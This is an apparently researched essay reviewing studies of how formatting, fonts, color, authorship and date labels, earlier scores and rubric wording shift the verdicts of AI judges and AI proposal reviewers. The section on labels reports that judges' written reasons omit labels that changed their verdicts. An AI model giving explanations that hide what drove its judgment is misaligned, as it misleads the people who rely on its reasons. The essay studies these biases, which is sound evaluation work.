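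The study has no repeat baseline for the models, so it doesn't show how often their answers change when the format stays the same. Kang and colleagues chose the setting that always takes the most probable next word, which should make repeats identical but may not in practice, as Zhang and colleagues' repeat baseline of about 7% shows. Zhang and colleagues used a different task, but some or even all of GPT-4o's 5–7% could be ordinary inconsistency. The study did measure a baseline for its three human participants. Two hardly ever changed an answer. The third changed 16% of answers across formats but 24% when the format stayed the same, so the 16% doesn't show sensitivity to formatting.

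Kang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the smaller Llama model. When versions differed more in formatting, the model's internal states were further apart, and when the internal states were further apart, the answers differed more often. They conclude that the model fails to separate form from meaning. That may be true, but their evidence is correlational, and they did not alter the internal states to see whether the answers would change.

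*When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (2026) made about 11,150 variants of math and general-knowledge questions and tested ten models. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer more often than formatting and reordering did, by an average of 19.7 percentage points, even after the researchers matched the changes for severity. If that carries over to proposals, wording should worry us more than headings. Some of the gap may come from paraphrases that accidentally changed the question.

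The dispute over scoring also matters for reviews, because a program often extracts the score from the AI reviewer's reply. *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (2026) tested five small models on 150 requests and found that rewording a request for a single label could make a model reply in ordinary prose, which a program looking for the label then scores incorrectly. In an experiment on proposals, the same fault could make one version appear to get lower scores when the software had failed to find them.

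### Text shown as an image

Liu and colleagues, who compared plain text with images of text, also tested whether the layout of the image affects accuracy. They rendered their 1,500 questions at three widths and with three sizes of side margin, changing one at a time, and gave them to two small open models. Accuracy ranged from 50.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 49.1% to 52.1% for InternVL3.5-8B, compared with about 59% for both when the questions were plain text. A narrow page lowered accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B but raised it for InternVL3.5-8B, so the results don't support recommending a particular width.

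In preliminary tests, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.5% on general-knowledge questions in Arial but 64.5% in a font that imitates handwriting. Switching between ordinary fonts made little difference.

Bian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optical Reasoning*, tested color as well. They took written reasoning for the questions in GPQA Diamond, removed the final answers, and showed it to GPT-5.1 as an image next to the question. Then they varied the look of the image:

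| What changed | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Difference, out of 198 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text color | 75.3% (green) | 79.3% (red) | 8 |
| Font | 75.8% (Termes) | 77.8% (Heros) | 4 |
| Font size | 72.2% (8 point) | 77.3% (14 and 16 point) | 10 |
| Text width | 74.7% (6 inches) | 79.3% (2 inches) | 9 |

The color results can't support Bian and colleagues' suggestion that high-contrast colors make key passages easier to pick out. Red beat black by only four questions, and a gap of eight between the best and worst of four colors could easily be chance. The poor result for 8-point type is more believable because Liu and colleagues also got their worst results with the smallest type.

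Page density had a larger effect on some models. Bian and colleagues shrank the images from 259 tokens to about 52. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 83.8% to 70.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 80.4% to 82.8%. One AI reviewer may therefore struggle to read a crowded page that another reads easily.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to perceived risk

All of these studies of prompt formats and page images use questions that have a right answer, and measure whether the model gets it, or at least gives the same answer when the format changes. Red text could change a risk score even if it barely changes accuracy on such questions. For example, a model could read "3% had a fault" correctly in both black and red, and still give the black version a 2 and the red version a 4.

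A drop in accuracy also isn't enough to predict how the average risk score will change. Suppose small print causes a model to misread "3%" as "8%" in some runs and as "0.3%" in others. Accuracy would drop, but the average risk score could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how often the model makes each mistake and how much each one changes the score.

Risk scores may also be less stable than answers to benchmark questions because most proposals, like Zhang and colleagues' advice cases, leave out information a model would need to calculate an answer.

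An experiment could measure both reading errors and effects on judgment by asking the model to report the failure rate before it scores each version of the proposal. If the model reports the wrong rate for one version, it has misread that version, and larger type or plain text may fix the problem. If it reports the right rate for both versions and the scores still differ, the presentation has affected its judgment.

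### Position, charts and colored warnings

The evidence above offers only hints about three other human predictions, and more direct tests may exist.

The first is about where a hazard appears in a long document. The order of two gambles affected the choices of the conversational models Ge and colleagues tested, but swapping two short options is a much smaller change than moving a table of failures from page 2 to page 60. A proper test would put the same table at the beginning, middle and end of a full proposal, and ask the model to list the failures as well as score the risk. That would distinguish a model that missed the table from one that noticed it but gave it less weight.

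In a test of foreground-only charts, the experimenter should first ask the model what the chart shows, because if the software dropped the chart, an unchanged score would look like good judgment. The experimenter then makes the same comparison used with people, between a chart of only the three failures and a chart of all 100 trials, and repeats it at a higher failure rate.

Zhao and colleagues asked a model to find red passages, not to judge a risk. Bian and colleagues colored all of the text, so no part stood out. A fair test of colored warnings would print the sentence about the failures in red in one version of the hospital proposal, and a sentence about the installation schedule in red in the other. Both versions would then contain about the same amount of red, so a higher score for the first would have to come from which sentence was red.

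## Labels, length and styling in tests of AI judges

Experiments with AI judges come closer to risk scoring than benchmark questions do, because the judge has to give an opinion on which of two answers is better, how good an answer is, or whether an answer is safe. Researchers have run many more of these experiments than tests of AI reviewers, but most involve short chat answers.

### How a judge experiment works

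In the usual design, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. The researchers then add a cue that should not matter, such as a label or some padding, and ask again. They swap the order of the answers to test the effect of position.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, build the repeat baseline into their measure of bias. Their robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is added, and their consistency rate is the share that stay the same on a plain repetition. The bias is the difference:

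excess = consistency rate − robustness rate.

If a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts when the test is repeated unchanged and 26 when the cue is added, the excess is 16. This slightly understates the cue's effect, because a random change can undo a change that the cue caused. For example, if the cue changes 20 verdicts, random changes reverse about 2 of them and alter about 8 of the other 80, which leaves 18 + 8 = 26 changed verdicts.

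A cue's effect on a judge's measured accuracy also depends on which answer carries it. A judge that penalizes citations will look more accurate when one is added to the worse answer and less accurate when one is added to the better answer. Researchers who add citations only to worse answers could mistake this bias for good judgment.

### From the early catalogue to the judges of 2026

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that AI judges favored answers because of their position or length, and favored answers they had written themselves. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that fake references and rich formatting swayed both AI and human judges. Ye and colleagues then collected twelve biases in a benchmark called CALM and found that even strong models showed several of them.

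In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's tests and added three of their own. They used two judges from CALM's time (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also tested eight typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The table gives the excess, in changed verdicts per 100, for the cues most relevant to proposals:

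| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the opposite order | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 | 8–18 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
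| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |

Position bias, the best-known fault of AI judges, has almost disappeared from the 2026 models. But all eight typed decision models still have it, even though the prompt told every judge to ignore the order of the answers.

The old warning that AI judges reward length is out of date, at least for padding. When the researchers padded the better answer with redundant sentences, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 86% to 95%, but the median 2026 judge's fell from 97% to 85%. A judge grading quality can defensibly mark down a repetitive answer, although the judges were also told to ignore length.

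Citations now count against an answer too. Adding one to the better answer cut the median 2026 judge's accuracy from 67% to 31%. The citations were invented, and some were implausible, so the judges may have been right to penalize them. The study didn't test real references, which are what most proposals contain.

Emotional tone had the largest effect. Median accuracy among the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30% when the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. However, both answers in these pairs were correct, and the "worse" one was only less clear and coherent, so an emotional rewrite could easily make the better answer the less clear one. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, as one would expect if some of them altered more than tone.

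The study also tests layout on its own, though only for the typed decision models. The researchers moved the same text from one block into separate labeled fields, which changed between 0.8% and 10.4% of verdicts, depending on the model. Solar Decide had the highest rate, but it changes almost as many verdicts when the prompt is identical, so its result is weak evidence that layout matters. The result for Clef Flash is stronger evidence, because that model repeated every verdict when given the identical prompt again but changed 9.4% of them when the layout changed.

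### Labels for date and authorship

A label can change an AI judge's verdict without appearing in its explanation. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair, the prompt labelled each text with an author (a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source) or a year (2025 or 1950). The researchers made up these labels, then swapped them and had the models judge each pair again.

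The verdict shift rate is meant to be the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but the published figures are net differences. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950, and 42% of the time with the dates reversed, so its rate is 30 points. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the true share of flipped verdicts may be higher. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of the judge's written reasons that mention the label.

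| Preferred label | GPT-4o, factual answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human over unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The label "expert" had a larger effect than "human", shifting GPT-4o's verdicts on factual answers by 18 points compared with an unknown source. The acknowledgment rate was zero for both judges and every label.

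The smallest shifts could be due to chance. With 100 pairs, a shift of 4 points can come from four changed verdicts, and four random changes all go the same way one time in eight. The study also didn't measure how often verdicts change when the same comparison is repeated. Still, all 16 figures in the table are in the expected direction, and chance is a poor explanation for the larger ones.

In February 2026, the same group and two colleagues extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, report these results for the stories, with the verdict shift in points followed by the acknowledgment rate:

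| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 7 / 0% | 19 / 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 45 / 1.5% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 / 5% | 25 / 0% | 74 / 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 25 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0% | 11 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |

On factual answers, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%, while the other four judges never mentioned it. Despite these mentions, the date still shifted Gemma's verdicts by 37 points and Qwen's by 32.

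Gender and ethnicity labels had small, inconsistent effects. Gemma and Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their explanations on factual answers, though the label shifted those verdicts by 0 and −3 points. So a judge's explanation can mention a label that didn't affect its verdict and omit one that did.

The acknowledgment rate covers all verdicts, including those that the label did not change, so a low rate does not always show that a judge's explanations are inaccurate. Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71 points means that at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories got a different verdict after the swap. The dates must have changed at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs, so accurate explanations would have mentioned the dates at least 35% of the time, but Haiku's never did. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives only 8%, and the prompt asked for a brief explanation,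 so GPT-4o's failure to mention the dates is weaker evidence of inaccuracy.

Some of these preferences are also reasonable. A factual answer from 1950 may be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown source. A judge that can't check the facts has some reason to use such labels, just as a reader can learn something from a speaker's choice of frame. This defense is much weaker for stories. Even when a preference is reasonable, someone who relies on the judge's written reasons won't learn about it. If the hospital proposal said that independent experts had prepared it, an AI reviewer might give it a lower risk score but cite the thorough testing as the reason.

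Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether AI judges keep their verdicts after a false label is corrected. Five small open models compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so the right answer was a tie. The models first received false labels saying which summary came from a language model and which from older software, and then received the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, they changed 76–85% of their verdicts. When they had to write notes with quotations first and score from those notes alone, they changed 5–22%.

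Part of that improvement probably comes from ties. The models almost never declared a tie when given the ordinary prompt, but did so in 82–94% of cases when they worked from notes without labels.

Tapwal and colleagues also conclude that labels lead judges to change their reasons even when the verdict stays the same. This conclusion is harder to accept, because their distance scores of 0.75–0.81 would mean that two explanations of the same verdict are less alike than unrelated texts usually are.

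### Earlier scores

A resubmitted proposal may arrive with its old score, and some systems pass one model's score to the next. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) studied how seeing an earlier score affects the new one. Their set-up is closer to proposal review than the paired comparisons are, because the judge scores a single text. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

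Each model read every text under three conditions. The prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric, or it added that the text was a revision, or it also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from below the pass mark, so it held no information about the text. Compared with the plain prompt, the prompt with the earlier score had these effects:

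| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically clear for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. It was smallest for code reviews, averaging 0.05 points, and averaged between 0.28 and 0.34 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

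Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring, after the human tendency to move an estimate toward a number one has just seen. If anchoring was the cause, an earlier score of 1.0 should have lowered the new score more than an earlier score of 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. The model may have been responding to being told that the text had already failed. On a summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score, which is consistent with anchoring. Two texts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

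Lowering the score was not obviously a mistake, because an earlier score adds information rather than just changing how the same facts are presented. Nobody told the judges that the score was random, and a real rejection would be some evidence of a problem.

A second experiment shows the harm more clearly because it had correct answers to compare against. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 human-labelled messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. Another model had already classified the messages and got about half of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it did not see that model's label, but only 11.3% when it did. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the messages that the first model had classified correctly fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers showed it a wrong label.

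They also tried two remedies, a warning to disregard earlier judgments and a request for step-by-step analysis. The warning appeared to remove the loss of accuracy on the marketing messages, with an estimated change of zero (95% confidence interval −5.0 to +4.6 points). It did not help with the one summary they tested, where the score dropped by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it.

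### Verdicts about safety

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked eleven older models which of two chat answers was safer. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one included an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. In the other, the answers came from two different models, and the researchers measured how much apologies changed the rate at which one model beat the other. Positive figures mean that the apology helped:

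| Judge | Nearly identical answers | Answers from different models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

Chatbots often apologize when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies and safe answers tend to occur together. Most of the judges seem to have treated an apology as a sign of safety even when the answers were otherwise the same. The judges that agreed with human raters more often were not reliably less sensitive to irrelevant wording.

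Other studies ask the judge for a verdict on one reply at a time. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested specialized safety models on replies that another model had rewritten in different styles. One style raised the share of unsafe replies that a judge passed as safe by up to 24 percentage points, though the styles had almost no effect on human judgments. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) left the replies themselves unchanged and found much smaller effects. Changes of tone alone reversed about 2% of correct verdicts for the two most sensitive of eight judges.

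### From chat answers to proposals

A small bias can look large when a judge chooses between two answers. Suppose the judge internally scores each answer and picks the higher one, and a cue adds 0.2 points. If the answers are otherwise identical, the one with the cue always wins. If the differences between answers are spread evenly from −2 to +2 points before the cue is added, moving the cue from one answer to the other changes the verdict only when the difference is smaller than 0.2 points in either direction, which is 10% of pairs. A judge that scored answers one at a time would overrate the one with the cue by 0.2 points in both cases.

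This would explain why apologies shifted GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts by 97 points on nearly identical answers but by only 15 on realistic pairs. The probabilities from Lukassen and colleagues' typed decision models are consistent with this explanation. In most of their tests, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which also flipped many confident verdicts.

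The order of the answers can matter more in realistic comparisons. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, it shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts by 11 points on nearly identical answers and 29 on realistic ones, perhaps because a judge can easily recognize a tie when the answers are almost the same.

Some studies deliberately choose pairs of answers close in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used answers that averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 and describes the design as a stress test. Brocai and Becker argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) that the pairs responsible for most of a judge's inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for ranking models. That is more reassuring for someone ranking chatbots over thousands of comparisons than for a company whose only proposal is near the line between approval and rejection.

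The scoring criteria also differ. CALM's prompt lists helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail, and tone or length can legitimately affect some of these. A risk score should depend on how likely the hospital software is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. A cue that changes a judge's view of quality might not affect its risk estimate. But it could, just as one weakness in a proposal led the grant reviewers to mark down parts that had not changed.

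A one-line label may also have less effect in a prompt with a 30,000-token proposal than in one with two short answers, because it makes up much less of the text. In Lu's test on full conference papers, the authors' names lowered one model's average score only slightly, but they were real names, not invented labels such as "expert".

The studies that score one text at a time are therefore the better guide to proposal review. They suggest that an earlier score can noticeably lower a new one, and that the effect of style on safety verdicts depends heavily on the judge. The order of proposals matters only when a reviewer compares them side by side. In such comparisons, the 2026 judges changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond the repeat baseline.

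## Grant proposals and security plans with known weaknesses

An AI reviewer that gives every proposal a 7 is never swayed by presentation, but it also misses every fault. To find out whether reviewers notice real weaknesses, some researchers plant a fault in a proposal, and others use plans of known quality.

### Faults planted in grant applications

Thorne and colleagues took six real applications to the UK's funder for engineering and the physical sciences, all from one computer science department. They devised 42 faults in funding, timeline, competency, alignment with the funding call, clarity and impact, and inserted them one at a time. One fault cuts a staff member's time from 40% of a full-time post to 1% without changing the total budget. Another replaces exact numbers with words such as "many" and "several". A review got full credit only if it criticized the fault or an obvious consequence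 of it, and unclear cases got half credit.

The researchers compared three ways of using the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. In the single-pass version, the model read the whole application and wrote one review. In the section-by-section version, it read four groups of related sections separately. In the panel version, it played five characters: a cost analyst, an ethics assessor, a technology evangelist, a methodological sceptic and an impact champion. Each character wrote a review and ranked the other reviews without knowing who had written them. The model then combined everything as chair.

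| Fault | Single pass | Section by section | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Competency | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| Average detection score | 17% | 29% | 17% |
| Reliability of scores (intraclass correlation) | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The rates for each type of fault come from the paper's counts. Nearly four in five faults went undetected overall. The panel did no better than the single pass, although it used about seven times as many tokens. Because of the cost, the researchers stopped the panel's runs at the highest reasoning setting a quarter of the way through, which may have slightly lowered its average.

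Thorne and colleagues think reading section by section helps because models reason worse over long inputs. But the section-by-section reviewer was also harsher. Its scores were about 1.2 points lower on the six-point scale, and 48% of the claims in its reviews were negative, compared with 42% for the single pass and 22% for the panel. A reviewer that makes more complaints will find more planted faults by chance. The researchers told the judges not to count generic complaints, but they don't report how often the same specific complaints appeared in reviews of the undamaged applications. The reliability result is better evidence for reading by section, since harshness alone would not make scores more consistent.

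The detection rate for alignment was high, but the researchers planted those faults in the funding call, not in the applications. They suspect that the model's training data contained many such calls, so it detected the altered ones as unusual. Without the alignment category, the overall detection rate falls to about 18%.

Only some of the clarity faults remove evidence. The reviewers never noticed missing connecting phrases or unexplained acronyms. They may even be right to ignore a missing "in light of these findings", because the facts are the same without it. But deleting numbers or methods gives the reviewer less evidence. If the hospital proposal said that the software failed in "a few" trials instead of 3 of 100, the reviewer should object.

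Models seem to have particular trouble noticing missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven system configurations. The best configuration found 71 errors, and all eleven together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions, including the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. The mechanics who overlooked missing branches in a fault tree had a similar problem.

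### Timeline charts and expert opinions

Applicants usually show a project's timeline as a chart, with a bar across the months that each task will take. Thorne and colleagues converted these images into text tables, with hash marks in the months when a task is under way. In the hospital proposal, the pilot's row might have marks from January to March and the full installation's row from March to June, so a reader of the raw text could see that installation begins before the pilot ends. The team had also tried Mermaid and PlantUML, two notations that software converts into diagrams, but the raw code looks nothing like a timeline. The detection rates for timeline faults therefore apply only to a model that received a carefully made table.

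Experienced reviewers for the funder also assessed 500 claims from human and AI reviews of two of the applications. They found that the AI claims were largely valid and that the AI reviews rarely contradicted the human ones. But the models concentrated on compliance, raising points about data governance, privacy law and environmental sustainability where human reviewers had usually just written that the ethics were adequate. The experts also agreed more with the models' praise than with their criticism, which is a bad sign for a system meant to find weaknesses. The correlation between how positive a claim was and how much the experts agreed with it was 0.61 for the section-by-section AI reviews and 0.26 for human reviews. For confidentiality, the experts saw only one section at a time, so they could not check whether another section answered a complaint.

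The study's main limit is that its more than 7,000 observations came from repeated runs on only six applications. Confidentiality also restricted the researchers to models they could run on their own machines, and larger models might find more faults. AI judges decided whether each review had found the fault. Their decisions seem fairly sound, because two of the three judges agreed perfectly with a human on a sample of 50.

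Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, using real applications with no planted faults. They had local models score parts of 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best model's scores, averaged over ten differently worded prompts, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the human reviewers' average scores. But the model gave most applications nearly the same score, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on a six-point scale, compared with about 0.8 for people. Some of this narrowness comes from the averaging, which reduces random variation.

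When scores bunch together like this, small effects of presentation matter more. If scores follow a normal curve, a rewrite that adds 0.3 points lifts an average proposal above 84% of the others when the standard deviation is 0.3, but above only 65% when it is 0.8. The Spanish foundation la Caixa already uses a language model to help reject weak proposals early. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), the foundation rejects a proposal without full review only if two human reviewers also judge it weak.

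### Security plans and a change of rubric

Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, had models write and judge plans for defending computer networks. They used seven scenarios, such as a ransomware attack and the theft of payment-card data. Each scenario had an attack graph, which maps the steps an attacker could take to reach the target. A plan was a choice of defenses within a budget, and its risk was

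*R*(*s*) = max over paths π of ∏ *p*ₑ(*s*),

where *p*ₑ(*s*) is the chance that the attacker gets through step *e* under plan *s*. In words, multiply the chances along each path and take the path most likely to succeed.

Suppose attackers can reach a hospital's records by email or through a remote login, and the hospital can afford two defenses. The two strongest both protect email, and together they would cut the attackers' chance of getting in that way to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. But the remote login would stay open, so *R* = 1. If the hospital instead buys the strongest email defense and a weaker defense that cuts the attackers' chance through the remote login to 0.4, *R* falls to 0.4.

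ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each wrote plans for 27 combinations of scenario and budget. The researchers added the plan with the lowest calculated risk, a deliberately poor plan, and two that followed simple rules. For the greedy plan, they chose the most effective defenses until the money ran out and ignored the attack graph, which is the mistake in the hospital example. For the coverage plan, they chose the defenses that apply to the most steps. Models from the same four families then rated all eight plans for each combination without being told where they came from.

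In the main experiment, the prompt defined risk and told the models to judge each plan by how much it reduced risk. A second prompt instead asked for strengths and weaknesses, considering the defenses' effectiveness ratings, budget efficiency and coverage of attack paths. A third version of the experiment also replaced verbal ratings with numbers. With verbal ratings converted to a scale from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent), the average scores were:

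| Plan | Prompt mentions risk reduction | Prompt does not | Prompt does not, and asks for numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest calculated risk | 4.82 | 4.59 | 4.74 |
| Plans by the four models | 4.29–4.63 | 4.28–4.65 | 4.46–4.81 |
| Coverage | 3.91 | 3.70 | 4.25 |
| Greedy | 3.55 | 3.92 | 4.55 |
| Deliberately poor | 1.76 | 2.17 | 3.32 |

The greedy plan's rise from 3.55 to 3.92 came from ChatGPT alone. If the other three evaluators' ratings did not change, ChatGPT's average rose by about 1.5 points. The further rise to 4.55 is harder to interpret, because the deliberately poor plan gained even more and the models no longer had to use a wide range of scores.

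Malacaria and Zhang call this a framing effect. If so, it comes from the rubric, since the plans did not change. But the two prompts are not equivalent. The second lists effectiveness ratings first, and the greedy plan does choose the most effective defenses, so ChatGPT may have given a sensible answer to a different question. The result should still concern rubric writers, who might think "strengths and weaknesses" covers risk well enough. As with the clinicians whose estimates depended on the answer form, scores from different rubrics are not comparable.

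The rubric also changed how much a misleading label affected the score. Labeling the deliberately poor plan the "optimal defender" raised its average score from 1.76 to 3.44 under the original prompt. In 26% of cases, the labeled plan scored higher than the lowest-risk plan had without a label. That share rose to 43% when the prompt did not mention risk reduction, and to 71% when it also asked for numbers. Presentation seems to influence the verdict more when the rubric is vague.

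Missing information also changed the scores. When the researchers hid the names of the defenses but kept the attack graph, the greedy plan scored 3.77. When they removed the graph too, it scored 5.42 and beat every other plan, including the lowest-risk plan (4.31). An AI reviewer whose software drops a network diagram could therefore prefer a plan that leaves a route unprotected.

The lowest-risk plan is best only under the researchers' assumed numbers, which the models never saw. The correlation between the models' ratings and the calculated risk also weakened on bigger networks, from −0.87 on the smallest to −0.27 on the largest. Some disagreement may reflect useful outside knowledge. In the payment-card scenario, numerical scoring led the models to favor a plan with a widely recommended form of encryption, although another plan covered the attack graph better.

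### Other effects of rubric wording

Even the numbers attached to a rubric's levels can affect an AI judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering but kept the meaning of each level, then converted the scores back and compared them with those from a repeat of the original test. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, no judge was entirely unaffected. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria the judge scores at the same time. Similarly, the human grant reviewers marked down parts of a proposal that had not changed.

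Detailed instructions can change how an AI reviewer works as well as how many errors it finds. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Claude Code, a coding agent, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when the prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and 61% when the prompt gave detailed instructions. For machine learning, the figures were 34% and 73%. The model and tools were the same for both prompts. The agent wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the astrophysics papers when given the detailed prompt, but none when given the short one.

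A clearer rubric may make AI judges agree with one another more without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric that caused the most disagreement among five AI judges. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other but no more with human experts. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

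### Robust or insensitive

Suppose four AI reviewers each read 100 sound proposals for hospital software and 100 faulty ones, in which the company has deleted its plan for returning to the old system if the software fails. Each proposal comes in two layouts, one with the table of test failures at the front and one with it in an appendix. A hit is an objection to a faulty proposal, and a false alarm is the same objection to a sound one.

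| Reviewer | Table at front: hits / false alarms | Table in appendix: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% / 10% | 80% / 10% |
| Inattentive | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Harsh | 90% / 85% | 90% / 85% |
| Impressionable | 84% / 31% | 50% / 7% |

Careful, Inattentive and Harsh all pass the invariance test because layout doesn't change their answers, even though Inattentive is useless and Harsh is nearly useless. A test that counted only hits would rank Harsh first.

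Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, measures how well a reviewer tells faulty proposals from sound ones by

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Careful scores 2.1, Harsh 0.2 and Inattentive zero. Impressionable scores 1.5 in both layouts. Moving the table changes how readily it objects, but not how well it tells the proposals apart. It fails the test of invariance and is still far more useful than two of the reviewers that pass.

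Real judges can resemble Inattentive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of a criterion for judging medical answers and kept the answers the same. The judge, a small 2024 model, reversed its verdict for only 17% of answers from one chatbot and 32% from another. Even a perfect judge might not reach 100%, because an answer that gives no dose fails both "states the right dose" and "states a wrong dose". Still, these rates suggest that the criterion often had little effect on the judge's verdict. Its verdicts might have looked stable if the researchers had only reworded the criterion without changing its meaning.

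In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested changes of substance and changes of presentation on the same papers. They took 133 papers and made 391 versions with broken logic, such as a conclusion that went beyond the results. They made another 540 with only surface changes, such as British spelling, extra white space, or tables moved to the end. They compared the reviews of each version with those of the original.

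None of the twelve AI reviewers reacted significantly more to broken logic than to surface changes in their scores, share of positive comments or number of comments about soundness. On average, surface changes had almost no effect on most reviewers, so if the researchers had tested only those changes, these reviewers would have seemed robust. A simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score stood out clearly, so the method can detect a reviewer that notices the flaw. Individual reviews varied a lot after surface changes, but the study doesn't show how much they would have varied for identical text.

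The reviewers in that study used GPT-4.1 and other older models, and some newer ones do much better. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 64% in machine learning with the one-sentence prompt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 12% and 11%. These were errors that a reader can check, such as wrong sums and misquoted sources, and finding them may be easier than noticing that a plan is too risky.

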